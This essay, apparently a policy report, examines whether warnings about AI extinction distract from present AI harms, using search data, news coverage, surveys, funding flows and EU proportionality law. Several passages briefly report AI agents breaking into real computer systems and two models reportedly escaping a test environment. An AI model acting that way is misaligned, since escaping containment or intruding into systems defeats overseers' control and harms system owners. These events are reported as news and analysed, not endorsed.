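Most of his measures had gone up. Well-known AI ethics researchers gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before, and Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan each saw a sudden jump during the warnings or soon after. President Biden's executive order on AI, announced in October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". In August the Ford Foundation made new grants to her Algorithmic Justice League and to Gebru's institute.

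The clearest sign of attention shifting away from present harms came from Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, where three of the four round tables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. Grunewald gives this less weight because an international summit is a natural place to discuss global dangers. Before the summit, its organisers similarly said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation.

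These figures show that interest in AI ethics did not collapse, but they do not show whether the warnings raised or lowered it. ChatGPT had just made AI a major public subject, which probably raised interest in almost everything related to AI.

Grunewald tried to separate the two influences using Google searches from January 2022 onwards. He assumed that general interest in AI drives searches about both existential risk and present harms, and tested whether the two still moved together after controlling for it. He found no clear effect for ten of his fourteen topics. For the other four, when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, interest in Bender rose by about 0.4 and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League by 0.3, while interest in copyright fell by 0.3 and interest in "AI ethics" by 0.1.

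Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring of 2023, but according to Grunewald's model they would have risen further without the interest in extinction. Copyright is therefore the best example of how interest in a present harm can grow even while warnings about extinction draw attention away from it.

The model is right only if nothing else affects both kinds of search, which is hard to believe. When a war fills the news, for example, people might search less for both extinction and Bender, and this would show up in the model as evidence that one drop caused the other. Grunewald himself calls the model inaccurate and the evidence weak. Häggström thinks the results point quite clearly to a net gain for AI ethics in 2023, but agrees that they don't support a strong conclusion about the cause.

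Later writers have relied on Grunewald's work more than it justifies. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct the distraction argument premise by premise and find it largely unsupported. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Much of their evidence that interest in present harms did not decline comes from Grunewald, so it does not independently confirm his findings.

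Their own examples are more useful. They point out that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than fear of extinction. They also note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems in 2024 but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

Newsom's choices are good evidence that a politician can hear warnings of catastrophe and still act on present harms. They are weaker evidence about legislative time, because a bill takes up time in hearings and negotiations even if the governor later vetoes it. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about present harms might prioritize removing biased and toxic material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might consider that useless for preventing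 extinction.

### What newspapers print and parliaments debate

Extinction probably does not dominate the news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorts a worldwide sample of news articles by the type of risk they cover. Societal risks account for 50.6 per cent of the articles and existential risks for 7.24 per cent. This method counts a front-page story the same as a short item inside the paper, but extinction would need far more prominent coverage than everything else to dominate with such a small share.

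Coverage also varies around this average by country and by an outlet's political leaning, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Misinformation gets a similar share of coverage from left-leaning and right-leaning American outlets, at 21.6 and 20.8 per cent. In another category, right-leaning outlets concentrated on AI with dangerous capabilities that might cause mass harm or extinction. A person who relies on one or two such outlets could reasonably feel that coverage of extinction is everywhere.

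In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) studied opinion articles in leading Swedish newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Their preliminary finding was that academics steered the debate while politicians stayed fairly quiet. They also suggest that the debate has become more concerned with risk. If other countries are similar, a quarrel between two groups of researchers could affect what the public reads about AI more than it would in a field where politicians set the agenda.

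Parliaments are a better place to look for a fixed pool of attention, because their time is limited. In the 33 parliaments covered by *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), AI's share of all substantive speech rose from 1.06 per cent in 2023 to 1.70 per cent in 2026, and the share of AI speech connected with work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 per cent.

Multiplying these figures shows that discussion of AI and work tripled, from about 0.19 to 0.57 per cent of all speech. Politicians' discussion of other AI topics also grew, from about 0.87 to 1.13 per cent, so the extra time spent on AI and work must have come from subjects other than AI.

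That is consistent with total attention to AI growing, at least for jobs. But the study does not count speeches about extinction, and AI's growing importance may have increased discussion of both extinction and present harms without either helping the other. To tell whether warnings about extinction reduce or increase attention to present harms, researchers would need to track coverage of those harms through a sudden surge of interest in extinction.

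### Jacob Coxon's resignation as a test

There was such a surge in early September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and his warning spread everywhere within days.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard the episode as proof of a warped media environment. They say the summer's security incidents, in which AI agents broke into real computer systems, got only a few headlines and orders of magnitude less attention than Coxon. Narayanan no longer believes the distraction argument in its usual form. In 2025 he said publicly that he had been wrong about it and that the two communities had often benefited from each other's influence on policy. He criticizes the coverage of Coxon because he thinks the press finds extinction more exciting than dangers with better evidence behind them.

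Coxon's post had more than 115 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares it with posts about earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days.

Coxon's warning reached perhaps twenty to a hundred times as many people as similar ones. But this estimate compares it only with other resignations, and it counts views of a post, not news articles. Nobody seems to have published a count of articles about Coxon and about the security incidents, so the claim about orders of magnitude is plausible but unverified.

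Narayanan and Kapoor may also understate how much notice the incidents got. According to Fortune (2026), the incidents caused a stir. Lichtenberg mentions that after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a test environment, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a July letter asking the American government to support tools for pacing AI development.

If it were confirmed that Coxon got more coverage than the break-ins, that would show which story editors preferred. It would not show that extinction warnings crowded out coverage of present harms, because both stories were about AI getting out of control. Critics who put present harms first want to know whether articles about wrongful arrests or biased hiring software became rarer that month.

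A writer for Talking Points Memo complained in September of being "flooded with articles" about the threat of AI. He called talk of extinction a distraction, mainly from disasters short of extinction. If he is right, warnings about extinction can draw attention away from warnings about less severe AI disasters, a possibility that neither Häggström's model nor the Zurich experiments covers.

A present grievance over data centres may partly explain Coxon's success. Lichtenberg points out that data centres were not a political issue when Hinton left Google in 2023. By September 2026, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64 per cent of respondents thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77 per cent were worried about higher electricity prices. People already angry with AI companies may have been more willing to listen to a man who accused them of recklessness.

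If so, attention spilled over from a present harm to extinction, the reverse of the direction people usually argue about. The timing fits, but Lichtenberg also offers a more ordinary explanation, which economists call an availability cascade. A claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, and almost any accident can start the cascade. For example, a post that an algorithm happens to promote on its first morning may end up with a hundred times the audience of an equally good one.

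It would be fairly easy to test whether warnings about extinction reduce coverage of present harms. Researchers could count articles about facial recognition, hiring software and exploited data workers in the three months before and after Coxon's post, then compare outlets that covered him heavily with outlets that barely mentioned him. If coverage of present harms fell only at the outlets that covered him heavily, that would be much better evidence of such an effect than anyone has now. A rise at those outlets would suggest that the warnings increase coverage of present harms.

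### High concern, low salience

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people who work on AI greatly overestimate how much the public cares about it. They distinguish concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked, from salience, which is how high people rank an issue against others. They say about half a per cent of Americans name AI or technology as the country's most important problem.

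Gallup asks people to name the most important problem without offering a list of answers. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, "advancement of computers/technology" stood at 1 per cent in April, August and September 2026, and below half a per cent in March, May, June and July. The July survey, published as Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), had 1,200 respondents, so fewer than about six of them gave an answer in this category. The rise to 1 per cent could therefore reflect a handful of people, and it would be wrong to read the August and September figures as the start of a trend.

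September's figure cannot show how Coxon's warning affected public opinion either, because Gallup began that survey on 1 September, several days before he posted it. The category also covers all technology, and Gallup might have counted someone who feared losing a job to AI under unemployment instead.

An issue can matter to people even if few of them name it in a survey, because each person may mention only one or two problems. In September, only 1 per cent named the environment or climate change, while 30 per cent named the government and poor leadership.

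If about one American in a hundred ranks technology as their top concern, people who warn about extinction and people who work on AI ethics have very little attention to take from each other. Persuading one more person in every hundred could double the total. A warning about extinction that draws in even a few new people might easily do AI ethics more good than harm, provided that some of them go on to learn about AI's other harms.

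Warnings about extinction may not be the best way to engage the public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that such warnings have failed to mobilise people for long, because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect the danger with their own lives. They say concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested such messages on 1,063 people.

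Coxon's post shows that a warning of extinction can reach an enormous audience, which was much less obvious before. It is less clear whether that audience will act, since viewing a post takes far less effort than joining a campaign or changing a vote.

### A contest over status

If people can worry about extinction and present harms at once, the bitterness of the argument about distraction is odd. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the two sides may really be competing for status. He points out that nobody complains that articles on police incompetence distract from police corruption. If anything, readers interested in one will want to hear about the other, and the same people usually campaign against both.

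Advocates for AI safety and AI ethics are mostly different people, and often rivals. If a government acts against extinction risk, it implies that those who warned of it were right and those who mocked them were wrong. The safety advocates then get more invitations and more benefit of the doubt on every other question about AI, including those the ethics advocates have studied for years. Byrnes does not suggest that anyone reasons this way deliberately. But even though people can worry about both extinction and present harms, this kind of status is zero-sum, because one expert can gain trust relative to another only if the other loses it.

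His theory would explain why people still make the complaint despite the evidence from Zurich, which addresses concern but not standing. It might also help explain why, as Häggström observed, calls to withdraw come mostly from AI ethics. Many people in that field believe the safety community has better access to power, so they have more reason to resent any further gain it makes.

One reader objected that Byrnes had misjudged how the matter looks to a sceptic, and compared the sceptic to a campaigner against police corruption who finds the newspapers full of claims that demons have possessed the police. She would call the story a distraction because she thinks it false, which explains her reaction without any rivalry between the two causes. She would also not want people to associate her cause with the story when it proved false. Byrnes replied that she might still be diplomatic if she thought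 of the believers as allies, and might tell them that they were right to distrust the police and wrong only about the reason.

If the dispute is about whether extinction warnings are true, AI ethics researchers are likely to object equally strongly whoever makes them. If it is about status, they are likely to be gentler when the warning comes from someone on their own side, such as a labour organiser or a critic of the large technology companies. Nobody has tested this, and the same person could easily have both motives.

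Status also affects who gets to advise policymakers. A parliamentary committee with room for eight witnesses on AI can hear five safety researchers and three people from AI ethics, or the reverse, but it cannot add seats because the public has become more worried. Raji made this kind of complaint about the Senate's 2023 forum, where she wanted more people from outside the companies. The critics' case is most plausible when people compete for a fixed number of places, which the surveys of readers do not measure.

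## Whether safety and fairness work compete for money and people

Funders can find more money and organisations can train more people, whereas a committee cannot add seats whenever more experts want to speak. AI safety and AI ethics compete for a dollar only if whoever controls it is free to spend it on either cause and would seriously consider both. Ana and Ben's foundation meets this condition because its board has one grant to give and is considering both applications. A donor who will fund only work on catastrophic risk does not meet it, however much they give.

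### Who pays for what

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on 1 November, Coefficient gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and will give about $1 billion in 2026.

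Coefficient's own figure for 2026 is similar to Manifund's, but its figure for 2025 is lower. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion likely in 2026. These amounts cover technical research, security and "fieldbuilding", which includes recruiting and training people. Manifund instead added up the published grants of two Coefficient funds, one of which deals with global catastrophic risks in general. The published lists omit some large grants, such as $160 million in 2026 for Resolution, a new organisation that will study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

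Manifund covers twelve other funders. Its figures for all thirteen total about $566 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026, but some of this money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient gives money to BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety and makes grants of its own. Manifund thinks this double counting hardly changes the overall picture. But a list of thirteen funders makes the field look less dependent on one couple than it is. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main round for 2026.

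The nearest equivalent for present harms is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations launched in 2025, promising $500 million over five years. The MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, lists the initiative's priorities as democracy, education, culture, work and security. The partners will spend some of the money through their own grant programmes and some through a pooled fund, which made its first awards in May 2026. According to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, ten organisations received $500,000 each, including Gebru's DAIR Institute and the AI Now Institute. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, in which the research group Data & Society will host discussions in libraries about how communities can influence AI. The remaining $10 million was for an open call later in the year.

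| Funder | Period | Amount | What it covers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | Technical AI safety, security, fieldbuilding | Committed |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026 | over $1 billion | The same | Expected commitments |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 main round | $63 million | Mostly existential risk, with a fairness track | Recommended |
| OpenAI Foundation | By September 2026 | $815 million | Medicine, protection against AI risks, civil society | Announced; nearly $200 million paid |
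| Humanity AI, all partners | Five years from 2025 | $500 million | Democracy, education, culture, work, security | Pledged |
| Humanity AI, pooled fund | May 2026 | $8 million | Twelve organisations working in those areas | Awarded |

Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026. This is a rough comparison. Fairness work will get only part of Humanity AI's money, which also pays for work on artists' copyright and AI in schools. The pledge also includes grants that the partners make from their own budgets, some of which they might have made anyway. But the table leaves out the money that governments, universities, companies and other foundations spend on fairness work.

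Still, no plausible adjustment would make the two sides' funding equal. Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety in August 2026 alone, about 70 per cent of what Humanity AI's founders promised to give over five years.

### Where the money would otherwise have gone

A large funding gap between safety and fairness work doesn't show that one is crowding out the other. If Coefficient gave less to AI safety, the money would probably go to malaria prevention or farm animal welfare before it went to fairness work. Coefficient has also funded global health generously during the same period. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, expects its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, up from $418 million in 2025, and says Coefficient's commitment will help it grow further (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

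In September 2026, Coefficient invited people to found new AI safety organisations through Project Tailwind, which offers from $200,000 to more than $200 million. The programme automatically filters out applications unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so someone who wanted to audit hospital software for bias would have no chance of getting this money. Spending it on a deception test therefore would not reduce the funding available for the audit.

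The same is mostly true in reverse. Humanity AI's partners want to hold companies to high security standards, but the examples the MacArthur Foundation gives are driverless cars and automated credit decisions. An applicant who wanted to study whether a future superintelligence would deceive its makers would probably have a better chance with another funder.

Funders' missions do change, though, and safety funding is now so large that a small overlap with fairness funding could matter. Coefficient's commitments to AI safety will rise by about $650 million between 2025 and 2026. If 1 per cent of that increase would otherwise have gone to fairness work, fairness work would lose $6.5 million, which is most of what Humanity AI's pooled fund awarded in its first round. The true share may well be zero, but anyone who concludes from the funders' separate missions that there is no competition would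 need to be confident that the share is far below 1 per cent.

### A fairness budget inside a safety fund

Both causes can get money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose original donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Most of its grants go towards reducing existential risk from AI, but since 2024 it has also had separate tracks for "freedom" and "fairness", each with its own reviewers. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* (2026) explains that some values have come to seem left-wing or right-wing, so a committee seeking consensus may neglect them even if they would benefit everyone.

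Reviewers estimate how much good another dollar would do at each organisation that applies. Software then calculates the grants from those estimates and how much the funders trust each reviewer. Reviewers in every track receive all eligible applications, so a safety project and a fairness project can compete for the same dollar.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund is the one fund where the two causes compete openly. For 2026, it planned to spend $2 million to $4 million through its fairness track. Manifund reports that the track's reviewers recommended $8.02 million, or 13 per cent of the round. In 2025 they had recommended $1.8 million, or 5 per cent. Over the same period, the main track's recommendations fell from $14.97 million to $13.49 million, while the round's total nearly doubled.

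But the "fairness" track may fund work that an AI ethics researcher would not call fairness. Manifund gives the track's total for 2026 without its recipients. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists the recipients for the year before, and shows that the total can include money for safety work. The three fairness reviewers were Kasirzadeh and Gyevnár, who later published the comparison of ethics and safety papers, and Irene Solaiman. They divided their $1.8 million among 21 recipients. The largest sum, $318,000, went to the Centre for the Governance of AI. FAR AI, which does technical safety research, received $170,000, and METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, received $15,000.

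The clearest example of fairness work, a responsible AI laboratory that Angelina Wang runs at Cornell University, received $170,000, less than a tenth of the track's money. The fund defines fairness broadly enough to explain its other choices. It considers a society fair when "morally arbitrary facts don't avoidably determine people's life chances", and it regards fairness as a step towards reducing future risks. A group that studies how to stop a few companies from controlling advanced AI could qualify under that definition.

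Applicants used the word "fairness" even more broadly than the reviewers did. Applications that named fairness as an aim, alone or together with freedom, received $14.3 million in 2025. Someone could therefore quote $14.3 million to show that safety donors support fairness, or $170,000 to show that they neglect it, from the same list of grants. The $8.02 million for 2026 might similarly include a good deal of safety work that fairness reviewers liked.

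### Competition for people

Money may no longer be the scarcest resource in AI safety. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its work. One of its grantmakers wrote in a May 2026 recruiting post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, that a new recruit would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that if Coefficient hires one person fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

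A reader who had worked as a temporary grantmaker for the Survival and Flourishing Fund was puzzled by this. He could immediately name five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million, and the fund's reviewers give away millions after a month or two of investigation. The Coefficient grantmaker replied that some projects are good but not good enough, that others are waiting for review, and that finding a founder for a new organisation takes much longer than answering an application.

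If the grantmaker is right, an extra dollar for safety may displace nothing for a while, because nobody has time to spend it. Hiring another grantmaker, however, could draw someone away from fairness work, since a person who can judge AI projects might otherwise have worked for the Ford Foundation, assessing hospital audits instead of deception tests. How often this happens depends on whether the two kinds of funder want to hire the same people. Safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, which suggests that many specialists would not move easily between the fields, but the recruiting post was also aimed at recent graduates, who could work in either.

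Safety funders could also make fairness work more expensive by pushing up pay, even if they take none of its funding. Coefficient encourages the organisations it supports to pay higher salaries to compete for talented people. Survival and Flourishing Corp, which runs the fund's grant rounds, has advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. At those rates, the DAIR Institute's whole grant from Humanity AI would pay one engineer for seventeen months to two years. Fairness organisations that have to match such salaries can hire fewer people with the same budget. However, AI companies compete for the same engineers, so salaries might be almost as high without safety charities.

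Competition is easier to see in university posts. A computer science department with one vacancy for an expert in "trustworthy AI" could appoint someone who studies discrimination or someone who studies deception, but not both. A foundation can influence the choice by funding only one of these subjects. Schmidt Sciences, which funds academic research, gave more than $10 million to 27 AI safety projects in 2025 and has since renamed the programme "Science of Trustworthy AI". If a department used such money to fill its only vacancy, fairness research would lose a post it might have had, but if the money paid for an additional post, the original vacancy would still be open.

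Teams that test models inside AI companies face a similar choice just before a release. A team with ten engineers and four weeks has forty weeks of work to allocate. If managers require thirty for testing risks from biological weapons and hacking, ten remain for bias and everything else, unless managers delay the release or lend the team more engineers. Greater concern about catastrophe could lead them to do either, so the total time for testing depends on managers' decisions even at this stage.

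### The UK institute's change of name

Safety and fairness work could compete for the same money and staff at Britain's AI Safety Institute, because one government budget paid for its staff and ministers could direct them to work on bias or on weapons risks. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. His department announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

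The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears that the government was moving from "safety" towards "national security". According to LBC, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how AI and data affect society, objected that ministers had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias from the agency's scope.

It is unclear how much work on bias the institute stopped. Kyle said that its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that it had focused on security from the start. If both were right, AI ethics lost its place in the institute's remit but little or no money. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) also wrote to the chair of the parliamentary science and technology committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, and mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge,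 which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI systems. That is a reasonable division of labour if those programmes have enough money, but neither his letter nor the announcement included a budget.

Concern about extinction does not explain the change well. The announcement mentioned neither extinction nor losing control of AI. The institute's new team would address criminal misuse and work with the Home Office on problems such as the use of AI to make images of child abuse. Those are present harms, as is fraud, so the government had dropped one kind of present harm and given more attention to another.

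Kyle did mention the more speculative danger at the end of his letter, writing that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so someone worried about extinction could still find support in the new remit. But this was one paragraph in a letter mostly about crime and national security. Politics is a simpler explanation for the new remit. The announcement came days after an international AI summit in Paris and promised to "unleash" economic growth, and Fortune (2025) compared Kyle's language with recent calls to avoid being risk-averse about AI.

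Concern about catastrophe may still have contributed indirectly to the institute dropping its work on bias in 2025. That concern was prominent at the British summit of 2023 and gave the government a reason to recruit experts on dangerous capabilities, whom a security minister would find more useful than specialists in discrimination. On this account, the safety community had helped build an institute that could easily drop its work on bias, though it did not force the change.

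### Fortunes from AI companies

The amounts in the table may soon look small. When Anthropic went public in 2026, investors valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, which KSL reported were worth $112 billion at the initial price. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares, worth $75 billion at the same price, into a new Public Benefit Fund. Coefficient and its predecessor have directed a little over $8 billion to all causes since 2014.

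If the founders spread $112 billion over twenty years, they would give $5.6 billion a year. Two percent of that would exceed Humanity AI's average annual pledge. With that much money, donors could pay for both the deception test and the hospital audit, and it would matter much less which one deserved the last million dollars.

None of this money is certain. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the founders' promise at $37.8 billion in early 2026, based on a valuation of $380 billion. The amount depends on a valuation that can triple within a year and could also fall by two-thirds. Many employees who might give cannot sell most of their shares until spring 2027.

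The Public Benefit Fund is even less restricted. Boston 25 News reported that it will be a limited-liability company, so it can pay individuals directly, which a charity generally cannot do. It also will not have to follow the rule that makes American foundations distribute at least 5 per cent of their endowment each year, which would be $3.75 billion on $75 billion. The accounting professor Brian Mittendorf told reporters that the plan was more an intention for the future "than an act now".

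It is also hard to predict which cause will gain more. Many Anthropic employees have links to effective altruism, so AI safety, global health and animal welfare are likely to benefit from their personal gifts. But for its own fund, Anthropic gave the example of AI's effect on jobs, which is closer to Humanity AI's concerns. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has a programme covering biological and computer security, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. Manifund expects the foundation to give about $250 million to AI safety in 2026, though by November it had not published a list of grants from this programme. One team has to choose between protecting teenagers from chatbots and testing models for dangerous behaviour, so it faces the same kind of choice as Ana and Ben.

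Plenty of money could also make both communities depend on the companies they are supposed to watch. Anthropic's safety policy recommends that independent bodies review the company's claims and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in it. Yet Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the latest version of the policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kind of organisation that might do the reviews. Transformer also quotes a prediction that donors from the industry will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". According to Transformer, groups that want to stop AI development, such as PauseAI, are unlikely to receive much. Transformer has a similar conflict, since Coefficient is its main funder, and it discloses this.

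Funding can influence a charity even if nobody makes a threat. Suppose a charity that audits AI models holds $10 million of an AI company's shares. If it publishes a report that reduces the share price by a fifth, it loses $2 million, which might cover the salaries of ten researchers. A cash grant avoids that problem, but the charity will still want another grant when the first runs out.

The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how tangled these relationships already are. OpenAI invited Redwood Research to take part. Redwood got its start with help from Coefficient and still receives money from it, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. A suspicious reader could therefore construct a motive for almost any finding that made OpenAI look careless. These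 ties are no reason to think Redwood's findings were biased, and Moskovitz and Tuna had already moved their Anthropic stake into a non-profit organisation to avoid profiting from it.

Some funders have taken steps to limit their financial ties to AI companies. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that when it invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it will normally give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets and has no role in AI policy. The Astralis Foundation, which supports AI safety in Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Governments may find this harder. The renamed British institute runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million whose backers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft.

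Organisations in AI ethics may lose more than safety groups by refusing such money. Many of them exist to criticise the companies, so accepting a gift could damage their credibility, whereas a laboratory that studies how to control AI can more easily describe a company's employees as allies. If safety groups accept the new money and their critics refuse it, the gap in the table will widen even though no donor has moved money from fairness to safety.

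### Evidence that would settle it

Annual totals cannot show whether safety work crowds out fairness work, because that depends on what funders would otherwise have done with the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could estimate this. Its software already holds each reviewer's estimate of what another dollar would achieve at every organisation, so the fund could rerun a past round with half of the safety applications removed and see how much of the freed money went to fairness projects. Critics would have little to complain about in that fund if fairness projects received 2 cents of each freed dollar, but they would have a good case if the figure were 40 cents. The result would be an upper limit, because the funders might have given less in total if there had been fewer safety projects to support.

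For foundations with separate missions, researchers could match grants across both fields. Manifund's Trace database tracks $3.5 billion of AI safety funding in more than 4,900 grants. Researchers would have to compile a similar list for fairness work, using one definition throughout, and look for donors who appear on both. Donors who sharply increased their safety grants after 2023 would be the most informative. If their fairness grants then fell while fairness grants from similar donors with no interest in safety kept growing, competition would be a likely cause, unless something else had changed at the same time.

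To tell whether the British government abandoned its institute's work on bias or moved it elsewhere, one needs to know how many people at the institute worked on bias before February 2025, what they did afterwards, and how much the rest of Kyle's department spent on the subject. If spending on bias elsewhere in the department rose by as much as the institute's fell, the government moved the work.

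Career histories could show whether the two fields compete for staff. By November 2026, BlueDot had awarded 95 grants, totalling $5.65 million, to help people switch to full-time work on AI safety or biosecurity. AI fairness is a small field, so it would have lost a noticeable part of its workforce if twenty of those people had left fairness organisations that could not replace them, but none if they had all come from industries such as advertising and banking.

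## How to judge whether a rule is proportionate when the risk is disputed

A government that overestimates the risk of extinction from AI imposes rules on people who never accepted the forecast, whereas a foundation's mistake wastes its donors' money. Nearly everyone in the dispute agrees that rules should be proportionate, meaning that they suit their aim, are no more burdensome than needed, and bring benefits that justify the burden. They disagree about which rules qualify because the benefits depend on how likely the catastrophe is, which is itself disputed.

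### The legal test in Europe

Proportionality is a binding principle of EU law, under which public authorities may not go further than their aim requires. Koen Lenaerts (2021), the president of the EU's Court of Justice, explained in a speech that the court took the principle from the constitutional traditions of the member states, and that the Treaty on European Union now includes it.

The Court of Justice's judgment in *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990) shows how judges apply the principle of proportionality when experts disagree about a danger. In 1988 the European Community banned farmers from giving certain hormones to livestock. Drug manufacturers and a trade association challenged the ban on five of these hormones, arguing that scientific evidence showed they were safe.

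Judges first check that a measure is suitable, meaning that it can achieve its aim. The manufacturers said that nobody could enforce the ban and that it would create a dangerous black market. The judges answered that inspectors had other methods besides testing meat, and that allowing only natural hormones would not obviously prevent a black market either.

A suitable measure must also be necessary. If several measures would achieve the aim, the legislature must choose the least burdensome. The manufacturers suggested informing consumers instead, but the judges accepted the legislature's view that advice and labels could not achieve what a ban would.

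Finally, a rule's disadvantages must not be out of proportion to its aim. The manufacturers expected large financial losses, but the judges thought that protecting health and fair trade could justify them. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Proportionality stricto sensu and the need for an autonomous EU rule-of-law review*, an EU measure fails at this stage if its disadvantages for some businesses are "wholly disproportionate" to its advantages, which gives legislators a lot of discretion.

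The judges upheld the ban without deciding whether the hormones were dangerous, a question on which national authorities had reached different conclusions. They left the choice to the legislature and would have overturned the ban only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". They were lenient partly because the legislature has wide discretion over agriculture. They usually examine national laws more strictly than EU ones.

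A court would therefore be unlikely to strike down a European AI law just because experts disagree about extinction. A company could still challenge a licensing rule by arguing that audits, a milder measure, would work equally well. If auditors could report only after a model's release, they could not stop thousands of people from copying it, so audits would not achieve the same aim. The company's argument would be much stronger if auditors examined the model before release and a regulator could act on their findings. But the proportionality test does not specify how likely a danger must be, so people on both sides of the dispute about the risk can claim that it supports them.

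### Cost-benefit analysis and precaution

Cost-benefit analysis is meant to give a more exact answer, since a rule passes only if its expected benefits exceed its costs. American agencies follow a guide called Circular A-4. In February 2025 the government withdrew a 2023 revision and reinstated the 2003 text, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 text lets an agency postpone a decision while it collects data, but warns that delay has costs too.

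*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) recommends cost-benefit analysis for catastrophic risks, including AI. Phillips-Robins thinks every decision implies a probability, as in the argument over Carla's vote. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein disagrees in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). If someone draws a ball from an urn without knowing how many are blue and how many green, the choice reveals nothing about the proportions. Sunstein thinks the chance that AI causes horrific harm within fifty years may be similarly unknowable.

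In practice, Phillips-Robins and Sunstein are closer than this suggests. Phillips-Robins warns officials not to rely on numbers alone when a rule's benefits depend on tiny probabilities of enormous losses. Sunstein wants officials to compare, at least roughly, how bad the worst outcome is and how much a precaution would sacrifice.

The main alternative is the precautionary principle, which governments adopted for the environment in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under it, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) extends the principle to human, animal and plant health and sets conditions on its use. Officials should start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible, compare the costs and benefits of acting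 and not acting, and review any measure as evidence arrives. The right response can be to do nothing, though a ban may sometimes be the only one possible.

The European Commission also describes a trade dispute over growth hormones in which the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that a risk assessment need not be quantitative. If courts took the same view of AI, a government could take precautions against it without endorsing anyone's p(doom). But under the same trade rules a precaution lasts until the science improves, and the evidence on extinction might never become conclusive, so a provisional restriction could last for decades.

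Under a stronger version of the principle, whoever creates something potentially dangerous must prove that it is safe. European law already requires this for medicines, pesticides and food additives, as EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* explains. Under such a rule, an AI company would have to show that its next model could not cause a catastrophe.

Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong version of the principle doesn't work as a general rule for all risks, because every option, including inaction, creates some risk and would therefore be forbidden. Releasing a powerful AI model might cause a catastrophe, but banning it might delay a treatment that would save lives, and licensing it might give a few companies dangerous power.

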